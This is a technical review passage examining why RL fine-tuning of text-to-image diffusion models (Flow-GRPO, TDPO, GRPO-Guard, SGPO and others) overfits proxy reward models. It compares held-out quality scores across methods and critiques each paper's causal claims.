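The corrected log-ratio averages zero, so the upper and lower limits are equally far from its average. For Flow-GRPO, the gradient factor becomes β·dt, which varies only with step length, and dividing each step's loss by dt removes that variation too. After both changes, the measured gradients varied about 2.5-fold across steps instead of 20-fold. For DanceGRPO, the paper gives the weight as β/dt, but cancelling the factor β·dt requires a weight of 1/(β·dt), so β/dt may be a misprint.

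The correction also makes clipping much more frequent, at least with the study's settings. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the team narrowed the clipping range c from 0.0001 to 0.000002. In the worked example, with η = 0.7 (the default in Bytedance's code), the corrected log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.0000029 at every step. About 24% of samples therefore lie beyond each limit at every step, whereas Flow-GRPO clips 10% on one side at the last step. The team also reduced the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0001. Smaller, more tightly clipped updates could reduce hacking even without balancing across timesteps. Running plain Flow-GRPO at the lower learning rate would help separate that effect from the effect of balancing.

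Wang and colleagues compared each method with and without their changes after the same number of training steps. The gold score is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and Unified Reward, each divided by the original model's score, so the original model scores 1.00.

| Model and method | Training reward | Proxy, original model | Proxy, standard method | Proxy, with GRPO-Guard | Gold, standard method | Gold, with GRPO-Guard |
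|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Text rendering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text rendering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

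The proxy scores in each row are almost equal, so this comparison is fairer than one at different reward levels. On text rendering with Stable Diffusion 3.5, GRPO-Guard removed nearly all of the loss in gold score. On GenEval it removed only about a third of it, and the model still scored 11% below the original.

The PickScore row gives reason to doubt the gold score itself. The gold score rose by 16% under Flow-GRPO, even though the faces were nearly identical across random seeds and the bodies had distorted proportions. As in the runs by Passaro and colleagues, the judges' scores did not reflect the loss of variety, and they evidently did not penalise the distortions enough.

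People also compared 100 pairs of images for the GenEval and text-rendering tasks and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard for image quality and overall quality. One hundred pairs are enough to detect a large preference, but not to measure its size precisely.

The usual alternative is to penalise drift from the original model, as Liu and colleagues did in Flow-GRPO to limit hacking. Wang and colleagues left this penalty out of their main comparison. In a separate text-rendering test, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 substantially slowed Flow-GRPO's learning. Even with the same penalty, GRPO-Guard learned faster and kept a higher gold score than penalised Flow-GRPO.

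### Balancing the gradient without correcting the ratio

TempFlow-GRPO changes how much each step contributes to the update but leaves the importance ratio unchanged. The paper first measured how much the randomness at each step affects the final score by making a single step random, keeping the rest deterministic, and generating 24 images for each of 200 prompts. The standard deviation of PickScore was largest when the random step was one of the first three, and close to zero when it was one of the last. The steps with the largest gradients in Flow-GRPO are thus the ones whose randomness affects the reward least.

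TempFlow-GRPO multiplies each step's loss by its noise scale σ√dt, normalised so that the weights average 1. The gradient factor is then proportional to dt, so evenly spaced steps contribute equally. The method also gives each step its own reward and groups images that share starting noise.

The full method learned much faster than Flow-GRPO. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in about 2,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took about 5,600. In an ablation at 1,200 steps, the reweighting raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92, a larger gain than either of the other two components gave. With HPSv3 as the reward on FLUX.1-dev, the method matched Flow-GRPO's 300-step score in 80 steps and drifted less from the original model. However, these comparisons use the training reward, so the faster gains could reflect faster reward hacking.

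Wang and colleagues tested for that in an ablation on text rendering, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 480 steps. They started from Flow-GRPO and added one change at a time.

| Variant | Correction to the log-ratio | Gradient factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | None | β√dt/σ | Gold score declined |
| TempFlow-GRPO's weights | None | β·dt | Learned much faster, but the gold score fell sooner |
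| Mean correction | Mean added back | β√dt/σ | Gold score declined much less |
| RatioNorm | Mean added back, noise scale removed | β·dt | Smaller decline, slightly slower learning |
| Full GRPO-Guard | Same as RatioNorm | β | Somewhat faster learning, and a much smaller decline |

The mean correction left the gradients as uneven as in Flow-GRPO, yet it considerably protected the gold score. TempFlow-GRPO's weights evened out the gradients, and hacking came sooner. If the large late gradients were the main cause of hacking, the results should have been the opposite. RatioNorm and TempFlow-GRPO's weights have the same gradient factor, so their results probably differ because of the ratio and the clipping.

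The mean correction may work mainly by restoring the gradients of below-average pictures that Flow-GRPO was discarding, rather than by letting the upper limit stop overconfident updates, as Wang and colleagues propose. In the worked example with the original range of 0.0001, centring the ratio leaves only about 0.5% of samples beyond each limit, so the upper limit would stop few updates. With larger updates, it would clip more samples. Counting the clipped above-average and below-average pictures for this variant would show which effect matters.

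The result for TempFlow-GRPO has the same weakness as the interval experiment by Shen and colleagues. Its model had a higher proxy score at any given training step, and that alone may explain why its gold score fell sooner. The ablation also covers only one reward, a rule that checks lettering, while He and colleagues reported reduced drift with a preference reward.

### What later comparisons found

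Ping and colleagues argue that correcting the ratio doesn't fix the underlying problem. Each ratio depends on one random draw of ε, so two pictures can receive different clipping decisions even when the model has moved equally far for both. Their method, Flow-DPPO, computes the exact KL divergence for the step, |Δμ|²/(2σ²dt). It blocks an update only if the divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would move the model further from where it started. The limit therefore applies to above-average and below-average pictures alike.

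The model was trained with several rewards at once, including GenEval 2, a harder version of GenEval. PickScore was also measured after training, on prompts not used in training. Drift is the KL divergence from the original model.

| Model | Method | GenEval 2 | PickScore on other prompts | Drift (× 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 22.07 | 3.81 |
| SD3.5 Medium | GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 22.32 | 3.33 |
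| SD3.5 Medium | Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 22.58 | 2.49 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | Flow-GRPO | 46.8 | 22.62 | 0.79 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | GRPO-Guard | 49.0 | 21.99 | 1.01 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | Flow-DPPO | 57.7 | 22.90 | 0.49 |

GRPO-Guard kept its advantage over Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which its developers had also tested. On FLUX.2 it drifted further than Flow-GRPO and scored lower on the other prompts, so the benefit may depend on the model or the settings. The PickScore column tests forgetting more than reward hacking, because PickScore was probably one of the training rewards.

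λ-Controlled GRPO also reports that RatioNorm controls late steps only briefly. In small single-GPU runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward, the squared shift at late steps grew to about 3.4 times the limit set for the paper's own method, and the reward fell from 0.8325 at training step 40 to 0.8126 at step 80. The paper's method predicts the shift and reduces a step's gradient when the shift exceeds the limit, and its reward kept improving. But a drop in the trained reward shows instability, not hacking, and the experiment had no gold score to test whether controlling the shift also prevents hacking.

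None of these corrections changes how the reward model scores images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO-Guard can't fully eliminate hacking caused by the gap between the reward model's scores and true quality. They suggest larger reward models as the next step, but using one to score every image in every group would make training considerably slower.

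## Do a shared final reward and primacy bias explain the hacking?

GRPO-Guard and TempFlow-GRPO change how strongly training updates each denoising step. Zhang and colleagues instead question the reward that drives those updates. In their 2024 paper on reward overoptimization, they trace hacking to two causes. First, earlier methods score only the finished image and give every step the same credit. Second, networks have a primacy bias, which is a tendency to overfit what they saw early in training. "Early" here refers to the first part of the fine-tuning run, not to the early denoising steps.

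### The case against a shared score

An inductive bias is an assumption about a problem's structure that is built into a learning method. Denoising is sequential, since each step works on the picture the previous step left. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method ignores this structure when it scores the whole sequence with a single reward computed at the end. They expect a model trained this way to favour features that the late steps produce, and so to overfit the reward.

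This explanation is plausible for ReFL and DRaFT-K, whose gradients come only from late steps. In policy-gradient fine-tuning, every step receives the score, so a bias towards late steps would need another cause. In Flow-GRPO, the sampler causes such a bias because it adds so little noise late in sampling, but it would do so whichever score the trainer used. Zhang's team found that hacking decreases when each step gets its own signal, but they did not measure hacking separately at early and late steps.

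### How TDPO scores a single step

Their method, TDPO (Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization), builds on DDPO, an earlier policy-gradient method for diffusion models. Reward models expect clean pictures, so TDPO adds a small network, the temporal critic, to judge the noisy ones. Each training epoch runs as follows:

1. Generate 256 pictures in 50 steps each, and store every intermediate picture x_t.
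2. Score each finished picture x0 with the reward model, which gives R(x0).
3. Have the critic predict that final score from each intermediate picture, which gives C(x_t).
4. Compute a signal for each step, R(x0) − C(x_t).
5. Go through the timesteps from noisiest to cleanest. At each one, update the image model with that step's signals, and train the critic to reduce (C(x_t) − R(x0))².

Suppose a picture ends with an aesthetic score of 6.4. If the critic predicted 6.1 from the picture entering step 10, that step gets a signal of +0.3. If it predicted 6.5 from the picture entering step 40, that step gets −0.1. DDPO would give both steps the same credit.

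The critic has only five layers. It takes its input from the reward model's image encoder, which saves memory and gives both networks the same image features. When Zhang and colleagues trained on HPSv2 but gave the critic the aesthetic predictor's encoder, the HPSv2 score rose much less.

### The critic works as a baseline

In reinforcement learning, a baseline is a number subtracted from the reward so that an update depends on whether the outcome was better than expected. TDPO's critic seems to provide one. It learns to predict the final reward, and the signal is the reward minus the prediction. Zhang and colleagues describe the goal as maximising this signal, but with a perfect critic it would average zero at every step, whether the image model was good or bad.

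A short calculation shows what the subtraction does. Write p for the probability that the model assigns to the next picture, x_next, given the current one, x_t. Each update follows the gradient of log p, multiplied by the signal. The critic's average contribution is

E[C(x_t)·∇log p] = C(x_t)·∫ p·(∇p/p) dx_next = C(x_t)·∇∫ p dx_next = C(x_t)·∇1 = 0

C(x_t) moves outside the integral because it doesn't depend on x_next, and the last integral is always 1 because probabilities add up to 1. It follows that

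E[(R(x0) − C(x_t))·∇log p] = E[R(x0)·∇log p]

On average, then, TDPO pushes the weights in the same direction as a shared final reward. The critic can make individual updates less noisy, but it doesn't change the training objective. This is an inference from the published formulas, whereas Zhang and colleagues present the critic as a source of new rewards for the intermediate steps.

Earlier work supports the inference. *DPOK* (2023), another reinforcement-learning method for diffusion models, subtracts a learned prediction of the final reward given x_t and trains it with the same squared error, purely to reduce variance. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51 and the aesthetic score from 5.57 to 5.60. Zhang's team left DPOK out of their experiments because it performs worse than DDPO and AlignProp and their computing resources were limited. Including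 it would have been informative because it has nearly the same critic without the claim about timesteps.

DDPO also has a baseline, a running average of past rewards (*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, 2025). TDPO's advantage over DDPO would then be a better baseline that takes the current picture into account.

The calculation also shows that a shared reward is a noisy but unbiased guide to each step, even when later steps correct an early mistake. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) raises a common objection to shared rewards, which is that an early step can make a mistake, such as giving an object the wrong colour, and still be rewarded because later steps fix it and the final picture scores well. This does happen with individual pictures, but suppose pictures with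 the mistake end at 0.84 on average and pictures without it at 0.88. Over many samples, the mistake earns less credit and training moves away from it.

### Where the equivalence could fail

The argument requires the critic to evaluate the picture that enters a step. Zhang and colleagues' update formula fits this reading, but their formal definition of the rewards assigns each one to the picture that leaves the step. Under that definition, C would depend on x_next and could not move outside the integral. An accurate critic would also already account for whatever the step achieved, so R(x0) − C(x_next) would average zero for good and bad steps alike, and the model would learn nothing. Since the model does learn, either the critic evaluates the incoming picture or the critic's errors provide the training signal.

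Clipping is a more serious complication. After the weights have moved, the calculation still works with the true importance ratio but not with a clipped one. TDPO clips at 0.0001 and makes 100 updates per epoch on the same images. Whether clipping drops a step depends on the step's ratio and the sign of its signal. The critic sets that sign, so it influences which steps are dropped.

The critic should affect timesteps unequally, even where the average update stays the same. Near the end of sampling, x_t almost determines the final image, so a good critic can predict the final score closely and the training signal shrinks towards zero. At the start, x_t is mostly noise, and the critic can do little better than guess the average score. The critic therefore removes the most noise from the updates at late steps. Under a shared reward, those steps receive a full-sized signal although the randomness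 they add hardly affects the score, as the measurements for TempFlow-GRPO showed. If random changes to the weights at late steps encourage hacking, the critic's noise reduction could be why TDPO helps, but no experiment has tested this.

### What the comparison with DDPO shows

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward at a time and tested it on others. They trained on the aesthetic predictor and tested on ImageReward, trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore, and trained on PickScore and tested on HPSv2. The tests between HPSv2 and PickScore are weak because both rewards derive from CLIP. For the aesthetic predictor, they used 45 animal names as prompts and later tested the models on eight unseen animals and on prompts about colour, number and position.

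They ran DDPO in two versions, with 2 and with 100 weight updates per epoch, because TDPO itself makes 100.

| Setting | DDPO-2 | DDPO-100 | TDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates per epoch | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Denoising steps averaged in each update | 6,400 | 128 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Temporal critic | No | No | Yes |

DDPO-100 learned faster than DDPO-2 and hacked more. Both give every step the same final reward, so reward sharing can't explain the difference, but the number and noisiness of their updates can. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, so DDPO-100 can move the weights about 17 times further per epoch (100 updates at a learning rate of 0.0001, against 2 at 0.0003). Its updates are also noisier because each one averages over 50 times fewer samples.

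TDPO made as many updates as DDPO-100 but learned faster on all three rewards and kept higher held-out scores. This comparison is the fairest test of the critic. The result fits the baseline explanation, since a better baseline should help most when each update averages few samples, but it doesn't show that a shared reward causes hacking.

The team also compared example pictures from models at the same aesthetic score, about 7, so the differences can't be explained by one model simply having trained for longer. AlignProp's pictures all had the same painting style. DDPO's looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish". TDPO produced both paintings and photographs, with more varied backgrounds.

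The paper presents its hacking results as curves, and its only numerical table lists training settings, so the size of TDPO's advantage is hard to compare with results from other methods. The paper also uses cross-reward scores in place of human judgement throughout.

### Resetting the critic's neurons

In reinforcement learning, agents show primacy bias when they overfit their first experiences and then learn poorly from later ones. A common remedy is to reset part of the network to random weights. A related problem is dormant neurons, which output almost nothing for any input. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they reduce a network's capacity to learn, and resetting them helps.

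Zhang and colleagues tested whether this also holds for reward hacking. They gave each neuron in the critic a score:

activation score = neuron's average absolute output / average absolute output of its layer

Neurons with a score of 0 counted as dormant and the rest as active. The share of dormant neurons rose slowly during training, and dormant neurons stayed dormant. The team then fine-tuned on the aesthetic predictor, periodically reset different groups of neurons in the critic, and compared how well the image models did on held-out rewards.

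| Neurons reset in the critic | Reward hacking, compared with TDPO without resets |
|---|---|
| Dormant only | Worse |
| All | Worse, but less so |
| Active only (TDPO-R) | Reduced |

Contrary to the usual finding, Zhang and colleagues conclude that dormant neurons in the critic limit overfitting to an imperfect reward, and that primacy bias resides in the active ones. Their full method, TDPO-R, resets the active neurons every 10 epochs, and it held up better on other rewards than TDPO with a KL penalty on drift from the original model. But the paper's list of settings doesn't give the strength of that penalty, and a poorly chosen strength could easily make the KL version do worse.

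Resetting only the critic's active neurons reduced hacking, while resetting all of its neurons increased it. This is surprising because, with a threshold of 0, every neuron that ever responds counts as active, so the two resets differ only in what happens to the dead neurons. In the active-only runs, the share of dormant neurons rose sharply, so the critic was in effect becoming a smaller network that started again every 10 epochs. The benefit may simply come from the critic's smaller size, and training with a smaller critic from the start would test this.

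A variant of TDPO-R makes the dormant-neuron account harder to accept. It uses leaky ReLU, an activation function that lets a small signal through where standard ReLU outputs zero, and it improved the PickScore results further. If the variant used leaky ReLU inside the critic and kept the threshold at 0, hardly any neuron would have counted as dormant, so TDPO-R would have reset nearly the whole critic. By that account, this should have made hacking worse.

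It is also unclear how overfitting in the critic would lead to hacking in the image model. The critic learns to predict the proxy reward and has no information about true quality. An overfitted critic would be a poor baseline, so it would make the updates noisier but wouldn't push them towards a different kind of image. The reset result doesn't fit the variance explanation either, because a freshly reset critic predicts badly for a while and should make training worse. The remaining explanations are clipping and some effect of the critic's temporary errors, and the experiments don't separate them.

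Primacy bias would matter most in the image model, but resetting neurons there gave no support for it as an explanation of the hacking. The model's LoRA had almost no dormant neurons. Raising the threshold to 0.1 and resetting the neurons below it did not clearly change hacking. Resetting the active neurons destroyed what the model had learned and severely slowed training. The team didn't directly test whether either network overfits pictures from early in training, for example by checking whether the critic predicts their scores better than those of later pictures.

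No one seems to have independently replicated the neuron experiments. A replication would be feasible, because Zhang and colleagues have published code that trains on each of the three rewards and evaluates on held-out ones, with settings for eight A100 GPUs. So far, the evidence for primacy bias comes from one team, one older image model and one training reward.

### Measuring what each step adds

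Several teams have since given each step its own reward in a more direct way. They take the picture before and after a random step, finish both without any further randomness, and score the results. The difference is the step's gain:

gain = R(finished from x_next) − R(finished from x_t)

The steps' gains add up to the final score minus the score the starting noise would have reached without randomness. If a picture's expected score goes from 0.80 to 0.78, then 0.84, then 0.86, the three steps have gains of −0.02, +0.06 and +0.02, but Flow-GRPO would reward them equally.

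Gains are closely related to the critic. If finishing a picture without randomness gave exactly the average score of finishing it with randomness, subtracting the score from x_t would again be a baseline, and the score from x_next would be a less noisy stand-in for R(x0). The average update would then still match that of a shared reward. In practice, the deterministic score matches the average only loosely. *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) plots the gains at a common noise setting for Flow-GRPO and finds nearly all of them negative at late steps, so the random sampler usually ends with a lower score than the deterministic one.

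Savani's team measured PickScore gains on 256 GenEval prompts and found that they were large at early steps and shrank towards the end. The team therefore divides all gains by one common standard deviation, because scaling each step separately would inflate late gains that are mostly noise. They mainly claim faster convergence and better sample efficiency. But a model that learns a flawed reward faster could also hack it faster, so speed alone is not evidence that step rewards limit hacking.

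### Do step-specific rewards reduce hacking?

Two papers report held-out scores as well as learning speed. In *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment*, Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) present VGPO, which changes Flow-GRPO in two ways. First, it gives each step its own value. The reward model scores the predicted clean image after every step, and a step's value is the discounted sum of its own score and those of all later steps. Second, VGPO changes how the advantage is computed. Flow-GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns tiny differences into strong signals when a group's scores are nearly equal. VGPO adds a term proportional to the value, so that training still has a signal when the scores become equal.

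The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text rendering and tested each change alone. DeQA is a model that rates image quality. Only the last row includes a penalty for drifting from the original model.

| Method | Text accuracy (trained) | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | Unified Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.07 |
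| Flow-GRPO | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 2.82 |
| Step values only | 0.94 | 5.10 | 3.86 | 0.73 | 21.98 | 2.92 |
| Changed advantage only | 0.94 | 5.21 | 3.88 | 0.86 | 22.27 | 3.02 |
| Both (VGPO) | 0.95 | 5.33 | 3.98 | 0.90 | 22.17 | 3.07 |
| Flow-GRPO with drift penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.14 |

Step values did reduce hacking. They recovered about half of the ImageReward and about a third of the PickScore that Flow-GRPO had lost, at slightly higher text accuracy. But the changed advantage, which is unrelated to timesteps, recovered nearly all of the lost ImageReward and most of the lost PickScore. Shao and colleagues credit the step values mainly with faster convergence.

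The bottom row is stronger evidence against the shared-reward explanation. Flow-GRPO with a drift penalty still gives every step the same final reward, yet it beat VGPO on four of the five held-out scores and nearly tied on the fifth, with some loss of text accuracy. On GenEval, the penalised version beat unpenalised VGPO on all five. VGPO still lost a good deal of quality on that task. Its DeQA score fell from 4.07 to 3.45, while Flow-GRPO without the penalty fell to 2.77.

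Unlike a baseline, VGPO's step values also change the goal of training. The sum includes the scores of predicted clean images from the middle of sampling, so training rewards the model for early predictions that score well. Savani's team uses only differences to avoid optimising these intermediate predictions instead of the final picture. A model can improve its early predictions by settling on one scene sooner, and Wang and colleagues saw this in hacked models. Shao's team reports good variety in example pictures but doesn't measure it.

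*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards each step with its own gain, except at "turning points", where the expected score stops moving against the picture's overall trend and starts moving with it. In the example above, the overall trend is upward and the second step reverses a fall, so it is a turning point. It receives the whole remaining improvement, 0.86 − 0.78 = 0.08, instead of its own gain of 0.06. This reward has the same form as TDPO's signal, the final score minus an estimate made from x_t. But the method chooses turning points after seeing the finished picture, so the baseline argument no longer guarantees an unchanged average.

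Their method, TP-GRPO, comes in two versions, and the stricter one counts a step as a turning point only if the improvement continues after it. Tong's team reran the competing methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium under the same settings, with a drift penalty. From TempFlow-GRPO they kept only the branching mechanism that gives each step its own reward, which makes it a useful test of that one idea. The text-rendering results were:

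| Method | Text accuracy (trained) | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | Unified Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.455 | 5.380 | 3.829 | 0.604 | 21.95 | 3.200 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.958 | 5.091 | 3.459 | 0.691 | 21.91 | 3.088 |
| TempFlow-GRPO, branching only | 0.969 | 5.086 | 2.762 | 0.632 | 21.35 | 3.017 |
| TP-GRPO | 0.972 | 5.092 | 3.251 | 0.643 | 21.93 | 3.160 |
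| TP-GRPO, stricter version | 0.965 | 5.111 | 3.480 | 0.738 | 22.06 | 3.260 |

TempFlow-GRPO's step rewards led to lower scores than Flow-GRPO's shared reward on all five held-out metrics. The same happened on GenEval, where DeQA was 3.403 against 3.861. If reward sharing were the main cause of hacking, these scores should have risen. TempFlow-GRPO's slightly higher text accuracy may explain part of the drop, but the stricter TP-GRPO also had higher accuracy than Flow-GRPO and scored higher on every held-out metric. How a method computes its step rewards seems to matter more than whether it has them.

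Tong and colleagues write that they saw no sign of reward hacking in their images. But in their table for text rendering, both versions of TP-GRPO scored below the original model on the aesthetic predictor and DeQA, so they lost some image quality even with the penalty. Results were better on GenEval, where the less strict version beat Flow-GRPO on all five held-out scores.

TP-GRPO's main speed result comes from separate runs without the penalty. Trained on PickScore, TP-GRPO needed about 700 steps to reach the reward that Flow-GRPO reached after about 2,300. Hacking is most likely in these runs, but the paper reports only the trained reward for them. Plotting held-out scores against PickScore for both methods would show whether TP-GRPO reaches the same reward with less damage to the held-out scores or only reaches it sooner.

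## Does selecting or weighting timesteps during training reduce hacking?

A trainer who suspects that some timesteps cause reward hacking can leave them out of the update, or give them a different objective, without changing the reward model. Researchers have tried both, mostly as additions to DDPO, and they disagree about which steps to leave out. Three of the methods, AdaScope, SGPO and PAST, come from one group centred on Peking University, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams.

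### Training only the middle of sampling

AdaScope, the method in *Do Less, Achieve More*, picks a first and a last training step for each prompt. At every denoising step it takes the predicted clean image and computes two gains:

semantic gain = CLIP score after the step − CLIP score before it

reward gain = reward after the step − reward before it

Training begins at the first step where the semantic gain stops changing, which the developers treat as a sign that the layout has formed, and ends at the first step where the reward gain stops changing. Training would therefore also end if the reward were still rising at a steady rate.

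AdaScope's developers argue that updates at early steps are erratic because so much noise follows each step that the final reward carries little information about it. At late steps, they say, the picture hardly changes, so little reward is left to gain and training overfits small details. They support the claim about late steps with a proof that neighbouring noisy pictures become more alike as sampling proceeds. The proof depends only on the noise schedule and contains no reward, so it shows that late steps change little, but not that they cause hacking. Savani's team measured large gains at the early steps, some of which AdaScope skips, so their results fit only the half of the argument about late steps.

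On average, AdaScope trained from step 5.3 to step 31.8. The paper's running times suggest a 50-step sampler, in which case it skipped about the first five steps and the last 18. The team added AdaScope to four reinforcement-learning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including D3PO, which learns from preferences between images, and trained each until it reached a PickScore of 22. The table gives each score without and then with AdaScope. LPIPS measures how different the images look from one another.

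| Base method | Hours to PickScore 22 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Aesthetic score | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 13.2 → 5.37 | 0.99 → 1.03 | 0.294 → 0.295 | 6.24 → 6.25 | 0.624 → 0.679 |
| DPOK | 14.0 → 6.76 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.301 → 0.300 | 6.14 → 6.09 | 0.639 → 0.651 |
| D3PO | 15.9 → 9.07 | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.294 → 0.297 | 5.76 → 5.89 | 0.599 → 0.647 |
| TDPO | 12.7 → 7.14 | 0.16 → 0.67 | 0.287 → 0.287 | 5.54 → 5.62 | 0.529 → 0.624 |

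A second set of runs stopped at an aesthetic score of 7 and tested PickScore instead. Across both sets, AdaScope improved 24 of the 32 quality and diversity scores, tied on four and lowered four. Diversity rose in all eight pairs of runs. The held-out rewards mostly changed little, though for D3PO at an aesthetic score of 7, ImageReward fell from 0.89 to 0.76. The exception is TDPO, a method designed to resist hacking, which had the lowest ImageReward in both sets.

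The paper reports a reduction in computational cost "by 59%" in its abstract but "to 59%" in its introduction. The measurements come close to both figures, but for different quantities. With DDPO, the time needed to reach a PickScore of 22 fell by 59%, while the time per training batch fell to 58% of its former value, from 4.55 to 2.65 minutes. DDPO had the largest savings. Across the eight pairs, the time to reach the target fell by 31% to 59%, and for the other three methods a batch still took 63% to 66% as long as before.

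The *Do Less, Achieve More* supplement adds a comparison on 13 metrics, with PickScore as the training reward. AdaScope had the highest PickScore, 23.01 against 22.94 for TDPO and 21.79 for DDPO, which puts it at a disadvantage on the other metrics. It still had the lowest FID, 85 against 129 and 148, and its diversity was almost the same as the original model's. The table gives no FID for the original model, which suggests that FID was measured against that model's own images. If so, a lower FID means less drift from the original model, which would be expected of a method that trains on about half the steps.

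People and ChatGPT also rated images on structure, aesthetic appeal, fine detail, match to the prompt and response to specific attributes. The paper concludes that AdaScope's images were better overall, but it doesn't state how many people took part or whether the compared models had similar rewards. Comparing the ratings for structure and fine detail would help test the late-step theory, which predicts that skipping late steps mainly protects detail, but the paper doesn't discuss the criteria one by one.

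The ablation doesn't test the late cut-off either, because no variant kept the usual start and trained through to the last step. The claim that late steps intensify hacking therefore rests on the whole method's results. The ablation compared the adaptive window with a fixed window from step 5 to step 32, with windows starting anywhere from step 0 to 10, and with windows ending anywhere from step 30 to 40. The adaptive window learned the reward best, but this measures optimisation performance, not held-out quality.

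### A different objective for each stage

Instead of dropping steps, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, give them other things to optimise. Their method, SGPO (Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization), divides sampling into three stages. The first ends when the curve of the signal-to-noise ratio settles, and the last begins when the semantic gain settles. The noise schedule normally fixes the first boundary for every prompt, so only the second can adapt. The rewards are:

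early stage: λ(t)·|noisy picture − starting noise|²

middle stage: final reward + (semantic gain)·|change in the predicted clean image|²

late stage: −½·|predicted clean image − original model's picture|²

The early reward pushes the image away from the starting noise, with a weight λ(t) that follows the signal-to-noise ratio. The middle reward adds an exploration bonus as long as the match to the prompt improves. The late reward does not use the final reward and keeps the image close to what the original model would have generated.

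Yan and colleagues claim that hacking is "fundamentally rooted in the temporal homogenization of rewards", meaning that every step receives the same score. They argue that this encourages shortcuts that raise the total reward without improving the picture. But 50 copies of a score add up to 50 times that score, so whatever maximises one also maximises the other, and repetition alone creates no new shortcut. Models trained with ReFL and DRaFT-LV also hack their rewards, although neither method spreads a score over the steps.

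One experiment comes closer to testing the claim. The team gave the final reward to the last step only, to every step, or to the middle stage only. They conclude that a reward on the last step alone can't support effective training, which is why most methods copy it to all the steps. This result is about learning speed, and they draw no conclusion about hacking from the comparison. They also don't state in the text how much better or worse the middle stage did than all the steps.

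Last-step training is weak here, despite the success of DRaFT-1, because policy-gradient training relies entirely on random variation, which TempFlow-GRPO found barely changes the score at the last steps. Evidence that late steps contribute little to policy-gradient training therefore doesn't apply to methods like ReFL.

SGPO's best evidence comes from a comparison at nearly equal proxy reward. The team trained each method on the aesthetic predictor until its score was about 6, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and then measured 12 other things, including these:

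| Method | Aesthetic (trained) | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | FID (lower is better) | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 95.2 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 21.12 | 0.793 | 0.271 | 63.3 | 0.643 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 101.4 | 0.517 |
| B2-DiffuRL | 6.029 | 21.09 | 0.965 | 0.279 | 53.3 | 0.647 |
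| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 49.4 | 0.653 |

DDPO and DPOK lost ground on all three held-out rewards, while SGPO gained on two and lost almost nothing on the third. SGPO's aesthetic score was slightly lower than DDPO's, but the difference is too small to explain the gap between them on the held-out rewards. However, the target score was only modestly higher than the original model's 5.5. The team also compared the methods at higher scores and reports that SGPO resisted hacking up to about 7, with a small decline late in training that it attributes to unavoidable over-optimisation.

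The ablation suggests that the division into stages explains only part of the gain. One variant used a fixed exploration reward at every step, with no stages. With PickScore as the training reward, it raised the held-out aesthetic score from 5.310 to 5.674, which is 73% of the full method's improvement (to 5.808). Adding the late-stage objective to the middle one improved CLIPScore from 0.239 to 0.244 but lowered the Inception Score, a measure of quality and variety, from 22.61 to 22.19. With the early objective also present, adding the late one raised both scores. The late objective also penalizes drift from the original model, and such a penalty reduced hacking in Flow-GRPO without any change to the shared reward.

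*PAST* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, keeps the final reward at every trained step and adds an intermediate reward, again the squared distance from the starting noise. A small classifier estimates how clean the current picture is. As the picture becomes cleaner, the intermediate reward fades and a drift penalty grows. PAST ends each training episode once the picture looks clean and the model's attention maps for related words in the prompt agree, which takes about 31 steps on average. With PAST, the time DDPO needed to reach an aesthetic score of 6 fell from 6.67 to 2.22 hours, which is where the paper's "up to 66.7%" claim comes from.

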